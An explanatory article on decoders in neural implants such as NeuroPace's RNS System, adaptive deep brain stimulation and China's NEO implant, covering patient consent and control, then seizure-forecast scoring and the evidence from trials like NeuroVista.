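# Machine learning in neural implants: prognosis, opaque decoders, consent and human control

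## Neural implants and the decisions they take part in

A neural implant is a surgically placed device that records from the nervous system, stimulates it, or does both. Older implants only stimulate. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon runs thin electrodes into a structure deep in the brain, and a pulse generator under the skin sends current through them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved DBS in 1997, for tremor, and doctors now use it mostly for Parkinson's disease. Newer implants also record. An algorithm called a decoder turns the recorded neural signals into an output, which may be a burst of stimulation, a warning, a chart for a neurologist, a movement or a word.

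These outputs inform decisions about a patient's care. A patient who gets a seizure warning can take a tablet, get out of the bath or ignore the warning. A neurologist who sees that seizures come mostly at night may move a dose to the evening. When the implant stimulates automatically, a clinician made the decision weeks earlier by choosing the settings, and nobody decides again each time it stimulates.

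Most stimulators are open-loop, meaning that a clinician programs the settings and the device keeps to them whatever state the patient is in. A closed-loop device senses neural activity and changes its stimulation in response. *Closed-loop Neurostimulation* (Sun and Morrell, 2014), a review from the implant maker NeuroPace, uses the term more broadly, for stimulators that respond to any physiological signal. One of its examples is a spinal cord stimulator for pain that uses a built-in motion sensor to change the current when the patient lies down, because a setting that works standing up can be too strong lying flat. This device responds to posture rather than neural activity, so it is not closed-loop in the narrower sense.

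### What the electrodes record

Nerve cells, or neurons, signal by changes in voltage, and what an electrode picks up depends mostly on its size and its distance from them. A very fine electrode within about a tenth of a millimetre of a neuron can register that neuron's individual pulses, called spikes, which each last about a thousandth of a second. This single-cell activity gives detailed information about an intended movement, but surgeons have to insert electrodes into brain tissue to record it, as with Neuralink's implant.

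A larger contact records the local field potential, the slower, summed voltage of thousands of cells around it, and cannot separate their spikes. Deep brain stimulators use this signal. Intracranial EEG is the same sort of summed voltage, recorded by strips of contacts on the brain's surface or by thin leads deep inside it. Neurologists also call the surface version electrocorticography, or ECoG. Epilepsy specialists speak of "EEG" and movement specialists of "field potentials", a difference that owes more to medical tradition than to physics.

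Electrodes can also sit outside the dura mater, the tough membrane around the brain. NEO, an implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle that helps paralysed people to grasp, records from there. This placement leaves the brain tissue untouched, as People's Daily Online's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use* explains, but gives a coarser signal than recording from single cells.

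### One signal, step by step

The simplest kind of decoder takes in a recording, computes features (numbers that summarise a stretch of signal), turns them into a score, compares the score with a threshold, and produces an output if the score crosses it.

NeuroPace's RNS System, a treatment for epilepsy, goes through these steps all day long. In November 2013 it became the first responsive neurostimulator to win FDA approval, as Citeline's *NeuroPace’s RNS For Epilepsy Becomes First FDA-Approved Responsive Neurostimulator* reported. It is for adults whose seizures start in one or two known places in the brain and continue despite at least two drugs. A surgeon fixes the stimulator into the skull and runs one or two leads to where the seizures begin.

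The physician can choose among three detection tools. The bandpass tool cuts the signal at its peaks and troughs and uses the height and duration of the pieces to find spikes and rhythms of a given frequency. The area tool measures overall signal energy. The line-length tool measures how far the trace travels up and down, and is the easiest to follow by hand. For a window of *n* voltage samples, line length is the average jump from one sample to the next:

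L = (|x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1)

A calm trace of 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 microvolts has a line length of 10. A jagged trace of 0, 40, −20, 40, 0 has jumps of 40, 60, 60 and 40, which average 50, so its line length is 50. Real windows hold many more samples. The stimulator computes line length over a short window, of 128 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and a long one, of 4 seconds to 16 minutes. The long window represents the patient's usual background. If the background is 10 and the physician has set the threshold at three times background, the stimulator fires in response to the jagged trace, which is at five times background.

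In the clinical studies, a typical burst of stimulation lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds at 1.5 to 3 milliamperes. Most patients received stimulation 600 to 2,000 times a day, for a total of less than five minutes. Very few of them can have been at risk of that many seizures. Physicians had set the detectors to catch patterns that only sometimes develop into seizures, and Sun and Morrell write that the system "is not a seizure predictor". They add that counting false positives and false negatives makes no sense, since nobody can know which detected patterns would have become seizures.

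Nobody can judge whether each of the decoder's detections is right, so the remaining test is whether patients have fewer seizures over months. In the main trial, with 191 patients, seizure frequency fell by 37.9% in patients who received stimulation and by 17.3% in those who did not, over twelve weeks in which neither patients nor assessors knew who was in which group. Because the trial compared stimulation with no stimulation, it supports the treatment as a whole but does not show how much of the benefit comes from the detector's timing and how much from the current.

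Adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) for Parkinson's disease applies the same steps to a brain rhythm. Beta-band activity, roughly 13 to 30 cycles a second, tends to be strong in the subthalamic nucleus (a small structure that DBS often targets) when a patient is slow and stiff. Medication and stimulation both tend to weaken this activity. Clinicians therefore use beta power as a biomarker, a measurable feature of the signal that they take to reflect a symptom or disease state.

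*Methods for Lowering the Power Consumption of OS-Based Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* describes how a research controller adjusts stimulation. The controller samples the local field potential from contacts that are not stimulating and stores the samples in overlapping windows. It converts them to voltages and applies a filter that keeps the beta band. It then raises the stimulation amplitude if beta power is above an upper threshold, reduces it if beta power is below a lower threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

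A faster version has a single threshold. According to *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?*, the controller estimates the signal every 100 milliseconds, waits 200 to 500 milliseconds after the signal crosses the threshold, and then changes the current over about a quarter of a second. This is fast enough to cut short the long bursts of beta activity that typically accompany the return of symptoms. The threshold comes from the tallest peak in the patient's spectrum and from what the paper calls "subjective clinician judgment".

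Some patients have no usable peak. Stanslaski, Summers, Tonder and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, found a sufficient signal in 84% of the people enrolled in ADAPT-PD, the main trial of the system Medtronic sells. They warn that some physicians had screened for a peak beforehand, so the true share may be lower, though earlier studies gave 78 to 95% in patients off medication. Even when the peak is clear, the rule sets the current by beta power and not by the symptom, so the current also goes up if beta power rises for some other reason.

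### Rules set by hand and models learned from data

In both of these devices, a clinician sets the rule by choosing the feature, the threshold and the response. With a learned model, developers give a training program many labelled examples, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. A model can have millions of these numbers, and nobody chooses them individually.

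A device can be fitted to one patient without its rule being a learned model. The spinal cord stimulator with the motion sensor also needs "training", in which a clinician has the patient stand and lie in several positions while the device stores the sensor's reading for each. The clinician still chooses the stimulation for each position and can look it up afterwards.

A decoder is opaque when users cannot tell why it gave an output, because it is too complex, secret or undocumented. A neurologist can explain a change in adaptive stimulation by pointing to the threshold that beta power crossed, but cannot always explain why beta power crossed it. With a large learned model, the neurologist may have no such explanation for the change. A simple rule can also be opaque if its maker keeps it secret. Both simple rules and learned models are subject to drift, a change over time in the signal, or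 in what it means, that makes a decoder less accurate. For example, a threshold set from last year's recordings may no longer fit the patient's current signal.

In epilepsy, the learned model with FDA approval runs outside the body. NeuroPace (2026) announced the approval of this model, ECoG Assistant, on 29 May 2026. The RNS System stores far more recordings than a physician has time to read, and the software picks out those likely to contain a seizure. Its developers used 124,450 recordings that epilepsy specialists had labelled. *SeizureID™ Accelerating Physician Review of Intracranial EEG Recordings from the RNS System*, an earlier conference abstract by Tcheng, Kuo and colleagues, describes a NeuroPace model for the same task, trained on recordings from the company's clinical trials.

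ECoG Assistant counts the flagged recordings over months and charts them by time of day. The physician decides what to do about them, and the software does not change the stimulation. NeuroPace's own figure, from its product page *AI ECoG Assistant*, is that the software finds 93% of the recordings in which three specialists had identified seizures. Without the number of seizure-free recordings that the software also flags, a reader cannot tell how much checking the physician still has to do.

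Researchers are testing implants with decoders derived from each patient's data. HealthDay's *Personalized Brain Implant Provides Step-By-Step Walking Boost For Parkinson's Patients* (2026) describes a trial of five people with Parkinson's disease at the University of California, San Francisco. The team identified the brain signals that accompanied each patient's left and right steps and timed the stimulation to them. The patients walked more evenly and had a lower risk of falling, but a trial this small can show little more than that the method can work.

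China's regulator approved the NEO implant on 13 March 2026, according to El Cronista's *China BEATS ELON MUSK and approves the NEO brain implant*. ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026) lists "brain-signal decoding software" among the parts but does not describe how Neuracle built it. Engineers normally fit a decoder for hand movement to recordings of the patient trying to make the movement, so NEO very probably uses a learned model to drive its air-powered glove. If so, an approved implant system already uses a learned model. The approved brain stimulators described here, the RNS System and Medtronic's adaptive DBS, still run on rules that clinicians set.

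Adaptive DBS reached patients outside trials only recently. Medtronic (2025) announced approval for the European Union and the United Kingdom in January 2025, and FDA approval followed in February. By then, according to Medtronic (2025), more than 40,000 people had one of the company's compatible stimulators, a figure that counts potential rather than actual users of the adaptive mode. A second system, from the Milan company Newronika (2026), received European certification in July 2026 and remains investigational in the United States.

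NEO is approved for people aged 18 to 60 with a spinal cord injury in the neck who still have some use of the upper arm but cannot grasp. The approval is based on few patients. Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant* reports 36 procedures, 32 of them in the multi-centre trial, with some improvement in grasp in every patient. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported that the first commercial recipient had the implant by July. That month, Qi's *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (2026) reported that a rival implant from NeuroXess had entered fast-track review. According to El Cronista, Neuralink and its American competitors Synchron and Paradromics were still running trials in mid-2026.

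Chinese reports call NEO the world's first approved brain-computer interface. This is correct if the term covers only implants that control something outside the body, but Medtronic had used the term for adaptive DBS a year earlier.

### Sorting the outputs

What happens with a decoder's output matters more to a patient than how the decoder works. The devices in use and in trials fall into five kinds, according to how that output is used.

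| Output | Who acts on it | Example | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information for the patient | The patient | A signal that a seizure is likely | Trials |
| Advice to the patient | The patient | An instruction to take a drug now | Proposals |
| Information for the clinician | The clinician | Counts and times of likely seizures from ECoG Assistant | Approved in the US |
| Automatic stimulation | Nobody at the time; a clinician chose the settings | RNS System, adaptive DBS | Approved |
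| Speech or movement on the patient's behalf | A machine, or the people who hear the words | NEO's glove; speech decoders | NEO approved in China; speech decoders in trials |

The information can concern different times. A detection is about the present. A forecast estimates the probability of an event, such as a seizure, within a stated period. A prognosis predicts how an illness or a treatment will go over a longer period of weeks, months or years.

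Ethicists often start from a shorter list of implant types. In *A Threat to Autonomy?*, Gilbert (2015) discussed the NeuroVista trial of a seizure advisory system, the first human trial of an implant that gave its user predictions, and distinguished three types. A purely predictive implant only warns the patient of an event. An advisory implant also tells the patient what to do about it. An automated implant predicts the event and treats it without first warning the patient or asking for consent.

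An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) on Gilbert's paper points out that predictive and advisory devices are not sharply distinct. A seizure warning already implies that the patient should do something, and advice can range from that vague hint to the name of a drug and the nearest shop that sells it. It is simpler to call both kinds advisory, meaning that they tell the patient about a coming event, or what to do about it, and leave the action to the patient. Gilbert, O'Brien and Cook (2018) say that a patient with such a device stays "in the decisional loop". The difference between information and advice still matters for the device's output, because a device can correctly warn of a seizure but recommend the wrong drug.

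The RNS System is harder to fit into this scheme. It looks automated because it delivers treatment without the patient's approval each time, but it doesn't predict an event, as Gilbert's automated implant does. Adaptive DBS doesn't predict either; it responds to current beta power. Both devices fit the category if "automated" means only that the device acts without the patient deciding at the time.

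The same stimulator also stores hourly counts of abnormal discharges. Baud, Kleen and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-day rhythms modulate seizure risk in epilepsy*, analysed up to ten years of these counts from 37 patients. The counts came from detectors that clinicians had designed for each patient. They rose and fell in cycles, most often of 20 to 30 days, and in the patients with reliable seizure records, seizures came mostly while the counts were rising. A neurologist can use this pattern to judge when a patient is at risk, and it could support a forecast for the patient. The implant therefore belongs in two categories, automatic stimulation and information for the clinician, and Gilbert's list leaves out the clinician. It is better to classify an implant's outputs than the implant itself, since a patient may be content with one output and object to another.

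Gilbert's scheme does reflect how much a device leaves to the patient, and so the patient's autonomy, which is a person's capacity to decide and act on their own reasons and values. The philosopher John Christman's definition, quoted in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, adds that those reasons must not come from "manipulative or distorting external forces". The review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* notes that engineers and neuroscientists use the word differently from ethicists. To an engineer, an autonomous device is usually one that runs without an operator, and such a device may increase or reduce the patient's autonomy.

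Informed consent is voluntary authorisation by a person who has capacity (the ability to understand and weigh the choice), has received the information that matters and has understood it. Patients give it before surgery, but clinicians may keep changing the device's settings for years afterwards. Human control is the ability of identifiable people to set, understand, correct and stop what a device does. The physician has much of this control over the RNS System, setting the detector and the stimulation and reviewing the recordings, while the patient can use a magnet to mark a seizure. NeuroPace (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that it had asked the FDA to approve programming by telehealth. Until the FDA agrees, patients who live far from an epilepsy centre must travel there to have a threshold changed.

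## Seizure forecasts: how they are scored and how well they have done

Seizure warnings are easier to check than the RNS System's detections because each warning covers a stated period in which a seizure either starts or does not.

In *EEG-Based Seizure Prediction Approaches Within Clinically Relevant Pre-seizure Windows*, Alasade, Gehani and colleagues (2026) distinguish seizure prediction from detection and forecasting, which studies often confuse with it. Prediction warns of an imminent seizure within a set interval, while forecasting estimates the risk over a longer period. A prediction is a yes or a no and a forecast is a probability, so an engineer can turn a forecast into a prediction by setting a threshold. Andrzejak, Zaveri and colleagues (2023) explain in *Seizure forecasting* that two thresholds give the low, moderate and high levels that some devices display.

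Whether a prediction counts as correct depends on two settings. The seizure prediction horizon is the shortest allowed time between the alarm and the seizure. The seizure occurrence period is the window after that in which the seizure must start. With a horizon of 5 minutes and an occurrence period of 30 minutes, an alarm at noon is correct if a seizure starts between 12:05 and 12:35. If the seizure starts at 12:50, the alarm counts as false and the seizure as missed. With an occurrence period of an hour, the same alarm would count as correct and the seizure as predicted. Alasade and colleagues did not pool the results of 17 studies because these settings and other methods varied too much.

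### Scoring a warning: a worked example

Suppose a patient has 4 seizures in a 30-day month (720 hours). The device's warning is on for 180 of those hours, and over many such months 80% of the seizures occur while it is on. An average month then has 3.2 seizures in the 180 warning hours and 0.8 in the other 540. The table treats each hour of warning as a separate one-hour warning and assumes that no hour contains two seizures.

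| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (S) | seizures during warnings ÷ all seizures | 3.2 ÷ 4 = 80% |
| Time in warning (W) | hours of warning ÷ all hours | 180 ÷ 720 = 25% |
| Improvement over chance, in its simplest form | S − W | 55 percentage points |
| Positive predictive value | warning hours with a seizure ÷ all warning hours | 3.2 ÷ 180 = 1.8% |
| Relative risk | (S ÷ W) ÷ ((1 − S) ÷ (1 − W)) | 3.2 ÷ 0.267 = 12 |

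Sensitivity means little without time in warning, since a device whose warning is always on has a sensitivity of 100%. A device that turns its warning on at random for a quarter of the time will catch about a quarter of the seizures. A useful device has to do better than chance, and the simplest measure of how much better is its sensitivity minus the proportion of time it spends in warning.

Andrzejak and colleagues describe a wristband study of 69 hospital patients in which forecasts beat chance for 43% of the patients. In that 43%, sensitivity averaged 75.6%, close to the example's 80%, but the warning was on for an average of 43.7% of the time. Putting these averages into the formula gives a relative risk of about 4, a third of the example's.

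A stricter threshold gives fewer warnings but catches fewer seizures, so researchers often plot sensitivity against time in warning for every possible threshold and report the area under the curve. An area near 1 means the device catches almost all seizures with very little time in warning. Random warnings usually give an area of about 0.5, though some scoring rules lower that figure.

For the patient in the example, a seizure is 12 times as likely in an hour with a warning as in an hour without one, and about three times as likely as in an average hour. It is still unlikely, since more than 98 of every 100 warning hours pass without a seizure. An hour without a seizure does not show that the warning was wrong, just as a dry day does not refute a 30% chance of rain.

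The patient is still at risk when the warning is off, because one seizure in five comes then. For this patient, that means one every five or six weeks. An hour without a warning is 99.85% likely to pass without a seizure, but this figure is high mainly because seizures are infrequent. An average hour with no device is already 99.4% likely to pass without one.

The positive predictive value also depends on how often the patient has seizures. It equals S ÷ W multiplied by the average risk per hour, so a patient with 40 seizures a month and the same sensitivity and time in warning would have a seizure in about 18% of warning hours. The length of each warning matters too. If the same 180 hours were divided into three 60-hour warnings, each would contain about one seizure on average, and about two in three would contain at least one, but the patient would have to be careful for two and a half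 days at a time.

Whether a warning is worth acting on depends on how burdensome the action is. In the example, a person spends 56 hours under warning for every seizure that occurs during a warning. Many people would go that long without bathing alone to avoid having one seizure in the water, but fewer would take a sedating drug for 56 hours to prevent one.

A patient could easily mistake a sensitivity of 80% for an 80% chance of a seizure. Doctors make similar mistakes. Andrzejak and colleagues cite research in which obstetricians mostly misread the probability of Down syndrome after a screening test. They add that they know of no evidence on how clinicians should respond to a seizure forecast.

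### Scoring a probability

Some devices show the patient a probability of seizure. Calibration is the agreement between these stated probabilities and the observed frequencies of seizures, and sensitivity does not measure it. The example device would be perfectly calibrated if it displayed 1.8% during warnings and 0.15% at other times. If it displayed 80% during warnings, the probability would be far too high, but its sensitivity and time in warning would be the same. A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting the observed frequency of seizures against the forecast probability. Points below the diagonal mean that seizures came less often than forecast.

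The Brier score measures how far the probabilities were from what happened:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast for hour *i*, and oᵢ is 1 if a seizure came in that hour and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The Brier skill score compares the result with that of a reference forecast:

Brier skill score = 1 − B ÷ B_ref

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast as good as the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If the reference always gives the patient's average risk of 0.56% an hour, its Brier score is 0.005525. The perfectly calibrated device has a Brier score of 0.005475, so its skill score is only 0.009. The skill score is this low, despite a relative risk of 12, because nearly every hour is free of seizures, so the reference is almost always close to correct. The device that displays 80% has a skill score of about −28.

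Skill scores for hourly and daily forecasts are therefore hard to compare. Xiong, Stirling and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting seizure likelihood from cycles of self-reported events and heart rate*, used smartwatches and seizure diaries, with no implant, and reported mean skill scores of 0.05 for hourly forecasts and 0.23 for daily ones. Skill scores also depend on the reference forecast. Some researchers use a randomly shuffled copy of the forecast, which is easier to beat than the average risk. The example device would score about 0.018 against that reference, twice its score against the average risk.

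Improvement over chance also depends on what a researcher means by chance. Andrzejak and colleagues imagine a device that issues warnings at random but never two in quick succession. A statistical test that assumes completely random warnings will correctly reject that assumption, and a careless reader may take this to mean that the device can predict seizures. They recommend testing against several versions of chance.

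A forecast based only on the time of day is one of the harder baselines to beat, because many people have their seizures at particular times. When Xiong and colleagues tested their forecasts on new data from six people, a model that used only the time of day had an average area under the curve of 0.69 for hourly forecasts, compared with 0.76 for their own models. Time of day did not help with daily forecasts, for which their models averaged 0.74.

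### The NeuroVista trial

NeuroVista's seizure advisory system recorded intracranial EEG from the surface of the brain and sent it to a hand-held unit, which showed a blue, white or red light for a low, moderate or high likelihood of a seizure. In *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system*, Cook, O'Brien, Berkovic and colleagues (2013) tested the system in adults with drug-resistant epilepsy, whom they enrolled at three centres in Melbourne between March 2010 and June 2011. Each patient had two to twelve disabling seizures a month, which started on one side of the brain.

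Surgeons implanted the system in 15 patients. In the first phase it only collected data, which the team used to fit an algorithm to each patient. Patients moved on to the advisory phase, when they began to see the lights, only if their high-likelihood warnings had a sensitivity above 65% and did better than chance. Eleven patients' algorithms met these criteria and three did not. The remaining patient had the device removed because of an adverse event before it had made enough recordings.

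Among the eleven, estimated sensitivity ranged from 65% to 100%. These figures come from the data-collection phase, before any patient had seen a warning. The 65% was the minimum required for entry, and the range excludes the three patients whose algorithms failed. The results with live warnings were less clear. Proix, Truccolo and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting seizure risk in adults with focal epilepsy*, report that ten patients completed four months of testing and that accuracy was above chance for nine of the 15 who had the implant.

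The trial's main purpose was to measure safety. Within four months of implantation, the team recorded 11 adverse events related to the device. Two were serious. One device moved out of place, and fluid collected around another. Two other serious events, an infection and a reaction at the device site, followed within the first year.

Cook and colleagues also measured anxiety, depression, seizure severity and quality of life, and found no significant change from baseline at four months. The paper's summary is inconsistent about whether those four months began at implantation or at the start of the advisory phase. If they began at implantation, some patients may have had little time with the warnings before the assessment.

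The small number of patients may be one reason for this result. A before-and-after comparison of eleven people is likely to detect a change only if it is very large, nearly a full standard deviation. The comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit or moderate harm.

The warnings may also have made little real difference on average. A warning light does not stop a seizure, so severity can improve only if the patient responds in time with something that makes the seizure milder, such as an effective fast-acting drug. Warnings can prevent injuries, but injuries are too rare for four months of data from eleven people to show a difference. Some patients may also have learned little new from the warnings. Andrzejak and colleagues write that several research groups have reported that patients can predict their own seizures better than chance.

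Warnings can also do harm. *Seizure forecasting*, a review by Karoly, Stirling, Cook and colleagues (2026), lists anxiety about high-risk advisories and misplaced reliance on low-risk ones among the ethical concerns. In an average score, one patient's gain in confidence could offset another's distress, and NeuroVista patients did describe very different experiences of living with the device. Karoly and colleagues suggest that future trials also measure patients' sense of control over their lives, which anxiety and depression scales do not directly capture.

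NeuroVista paid for the trial and employed four of the paper's 17 authors. The company stood to gain from a high sensitivity, so the choices that affected that figure deserve the most scrutiny, above all the decision to report it only for patients who had passed the entry test. The company's influence is unlikely to explain the lack of clinical benefit, because that finding was against its interest. The device is no longer available, as Proix and colleagues note, so nobody can repeat the trial with it.

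### Three ways of testing a forecast

NeuroVista's advisory phase was a prospective test, in which the team fitted the algorithms before the seizures used to test them had happened. Most studies of seizure forecasting are retrospective and use existing recordings. Researchers often cut these recordings into clips and label each clip as coming from shortly before a seizure or from some other time, so the algorithm only has to sort the clips into these two groups.

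A pseudo-prospective test also uses old recordings but imitates live use. The researchers train the algorithm on the early part of a recording, run it on the rest in order, and count every seizure and every hour of warning. At each moment, the algorithm may use only the data a device would have had by then. This is harder than sorting clips, but the researchers still have the whole recording and can try many versions of an algorithm until one does well.

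Researchers can blind a prospective test by not showing patients their forecasts, as Xiong and colleagues did with their six participants. Blinding makes the measure of accuracy more reliable, because people who see a warning may take a tablet and prevent the seizure, which would make a correct warning look false. But patients cannot act on forecasts they do not see, so a blinded test cannot show whether forecasts help anyone. To find that out, researchers have to give some patients forecasts and compare their outcomes with those of patients who do not get them.

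Testing a model on sorting clips can overstate its performance. Alasade and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of scalp recordings. Thirteen used the same public dataset, few tested a model on data from elsewhere, and many had a high or unclear risk of bias. One danger is leakage, in which overlapping pieces of the same recording end up in both the training and test data, so the model is partly tested on data it was trained on.

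### Forecasts from multi-day cycles

The NeuroVista system looked for changes in the minutes before a seizure. Another approach uses the slow cycles that Baud and colleagues found in the RNS System's hourly counts of abnormal discharges. *Under-sampling in epilepsy* describes an extension of that work to more than 200 patients. About 60% had multi-day cycles, often of 7, 15 or 20 to 30 days, and almost all had daily ones. The multi-day cycles were equally common in men and women, so the menstrual cycle cannot fully explain them.

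Proix and colleagues used these cycles to forecast seizures a day or more ahead. Their models estimate how likely a seizure is from the patient's current position in the cycle, which they call its phase. With a single cycle, a model of this type has the form:

λ = exp(μ + κ cos(θ − θ₀))

Here λ is the expected number of seizures in a day, θ is the current phase and θ₀ is the phase at which this patient's risk is highest. The number μ sets the general level of risk, and κ sets how strongly the risk follows the cycle. The probability of at least one seizure is 1 − exp(−λ). For example, if exp(μ) is 0.1 and κ is 1, this probability is about 24% on the riskiest day of the cycle and under 4% on the safest.

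The team developed the models on 18 patients from two Californian centres, using seizures that the implant had recorded. They then tested the approach on 157 participants in the RNS System's long-term trial, using the disabling seizures these patients had noted in diaries. They trained each patient's model on the first part of that patient's data, up to 480 days, and scored it on the rest. The test data covered 211,005 days in all.

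The researchers tested whether a forecast beat chance by comparing its area under the curve with the areas from 200 copies of the data in which they had scrambled the cycles. Forecasts for the next 24 hours beat chance in 15 of the 18 development patients (83%) and 104 of the 157 validation patients (66%). In the validation group, a simpler model that used only the patient's recent seizures beat chance in 27% of patients, and one that used only the day of the week beat it in none. For forecasts three days ahead, the cycle models beat chance in 39% of the validation patients but in only 2 of the 18 development patients (11%).

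A forecast can beat chance by only a small margin. The median Brier skill score for daily forecasts in the validation group was 0.13 among the patients whose forecasts beat chance and 0.07 among all 157 patients. The forecasts were well calibrated at low probabilities, but above 25%, seizures occurred less often than forecast. Retraining the models as new seizures occurred reduced this overestimation.

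The models typically showed high risk for three to nine days at a time. Such a forecast might help someone choose a week for travelling, but it cannot identify the hours when climbing a ladder would be most dangerous. The researchers therefore also made hourly forecasts for the development group by adding daily cycles and each patient's usual seizure times. These beat chance in all 18 patients, with a median skill score of 0.036. The diaries gave only the day of each seizure, so the team could not test hourly forecasts on the larger group.

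Among patients whose forecasts beat chance, seizures were several times as frequent on high-risk days as on low-risk days. The paper gives average relative risks of 9.4 and 3.7, one for the group with recorded seizures and the other for the group with self-reported seizures, but its results and discussion sections are inconsistent about which is which.

The 66% also applies to a selected group. The researchers screened 256 trial participants and kept the 157 with more than six months of steady recordings, at least 20 seizures, and seizures on fewer than half of all days. Another weakness is the use of diaries. In the NeuroVista trial, patients' diaries did not correlate significantly with the seizures that the implant recorded, according to Andrzejak and colleagues. Testing a forecast against a diary therefore partly measures how well it predicts what the patient will notice and write down.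 Proix and colleagues think that diary errors made their models look worse than they were.

A more serious problem is that the test was not fully pseudo-prospective, because the researchers worked out each day's phase with a method that also used later data. A live device has only past data, so when the counts dip, it cannot yet distinguish a passed peak from noise. Proix and colleagues acknowledge this and call their conclusions "hypothesis-generating rather than clinical evidence".

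Zhang, Sanger and colleagues (2026), in *Rhythms in longitudinal thalamic recordings are linked to seizure risk*, used filters that avoid later data. They studied seven people with epilepsy whose deep brain stimulators recorded from the thalamus. Forecasts from phase alone beat chance in none of them, while forecasts that also used the strength of each cycle beat chance in four. The two studies also differ in brain region, number of patients and forecasting interval, among other things, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the filters. Still, the result suggests that forecasts from phase may do less well in a live device.

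NeuroPace has an interest in these results because they would give its device a new use. Thomas Tcheng, who provided the validation data, was an employee of the company, and another researcher received fees from it. The study had no dedicated funding. The validation data belong to NeuroPace and are not public, so outsiders can check the code and the data from the 18 development patients but not the 66% figure.

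### What happens on continuous recordings

In *Multiscale predictive modeling robustly improves the accuracy of pseudo-prospective seizure forecasting*, Acharya, Conrad and colleagues (2025) ran six established methods for short-term prediction on continuous recordings from five patients at a Philadelphia hospital. The patients had temporary electrodes in the brain while doctors assessed them for surgery. The methods ranged from simple classifiers to large neural networks, and some had done well in public competitions.

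The researchers trained each method mainly on the hour before each of a patient's first three seizures and on calm hours for comparison, then ran it on the remaining days. Whenever the estimated risk crossed the threshold, a warning came on for 30 minutes. Because of this rule, random warnings give an area under the curve of about 0.3 to 0.4 rather than 0.5.

The median area under the curve across all methods and patients was about 0.35, no better than chance. Similar methods commonly reach 0.8 or more on selected clips, though the two kinds of area are not quite on the same scale.

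Part of this drop occurs because pre-seizure hours are much rarer in everyday life than in selected clips. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of pre-seizure hours and wrongly flags 20% of ordinary ones. If it is tested on equal numbers of pre-seizure and ordinary clips, 80% of its alarms are right. In a month with 4 pre-seizure hours and 716 ordinary ones, it flags 3.2 pre-seizure hours and 143 ordinary ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are right. Continuous recordings also contain many stretches that look like the start of a seizure, which researchers may leave out when they select clips.

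Acharya and colleagues then tried to improve the methods. A conventional algorithm classifies the last few minutes of signal by whether they resemble the run-up to a seizure. The researchers added a model that predicts the signal's features some minutes ahead, and fed those predicted features to the same classifier. A further model used the change in estimated risk over the previous 15 minutes. The first addition raised the area by 28% on average and both together by 51%, to a median of about 0.5.

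This gain may be overstated, because for each patient and method the researchers compared twelve combinations on the test data and reported the best. Some of the winner's advantage is luck, and a patient with a real device would have to choose a combination before knowing which would do best. Acharya and colleagues expect better results from permanent implants, because patients have few seizures in hospital and these may differ from the ones they have at home. But a permanent implant records from far fewer places in the brain.

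### Recorders under the scalp and recent trials

Many people who would like seizure forecasts do not want brain surgery to get them. A recorder placed between the scalp and the skull needs a smaller operation and can still run for months at home. In 2021, *Seizure Forecasting Using a Novel Sub-Scalp Ultra-Long Term EEG Monitoring System* reported a first analysis of one patient, who had 134 seizures in six months.

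A later study of six patients, *Seizure forecasting using minimally invasive ultra long term subcutaneous electroencephalography*, compared several types of model on existing recordings. Forecasts beat chance in three to five patients, depending on the type of model. In those patients, sensitivity was 64 to 80%, and warnings were on for 11 to 44% of the time. The forecasts closely followed each patient's daily pattern of seizures, so time of day alone might have given much of the same accuracy.

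Larger studies of these recorders have mostly tested whether people can tolerate them and whether the signal is good enough. At King's College London, ten adults with treatment-resistant epilepsy wore one for a median of 438 days and 18.8 hours a day, according to HealthDay's *Subcutaneous EEG system feasible acceptable for monitoring seizures* (2025). The researchers hoped to learn how to forecast seizures, but *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography* explains that the study was purely observational. *Feasibility and signal quality of the Minder® implantable continuous EEG monitoring® system* compares another recorder with ordinary scalp electrodes in 26 adults.

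*Real world testing and cost‐effectiveness analysis of subcutaneous EEG (REAL‐ASE)* (McWilliam, Viana and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial that will test whether six months of subcutaneous EEG recording in 33 adults gives doctors a better count of their seizures. A better count would also let forecasters train and test their models on recorded seizures instead of diary entries.

Prospective tests of the forecasts themselves are much rarer. Xiong and colleagues searched more than 6,000 publications and found only three groups that had run one, including the NeuroVista team. Their own test, which used a watch and a diary, started with 13 people, but seven dropped out of follow-up. Hourly forecasts beat chance in four of the remaining six. In those four, sensitivity averaged 56%, with 18% of the time classed as high risk. For self-reported seizures, these results are similar to those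 Proix and colleagues obtained from electrodes in the brain, so researchers still have to show that an implant forecasts well enough to justify the surgery. Several of the researchers on Xiong's study work for Seer Medical, which makes the app that issues the forecasts.

Forecasting works better than chance in many patients, but usually with long warnings and many missed seizures. Karoly and colleagues call its clinical value "contentious" and write that prospective validation in real life and approved systems for patients remain rare. They argue that the accuracy a forecast needs depends on its use. A modestly accurate forecast may be good enough for choosing which week to monitor a patient in hospital, but changing a drug dose is riskier and requires more accuracy.

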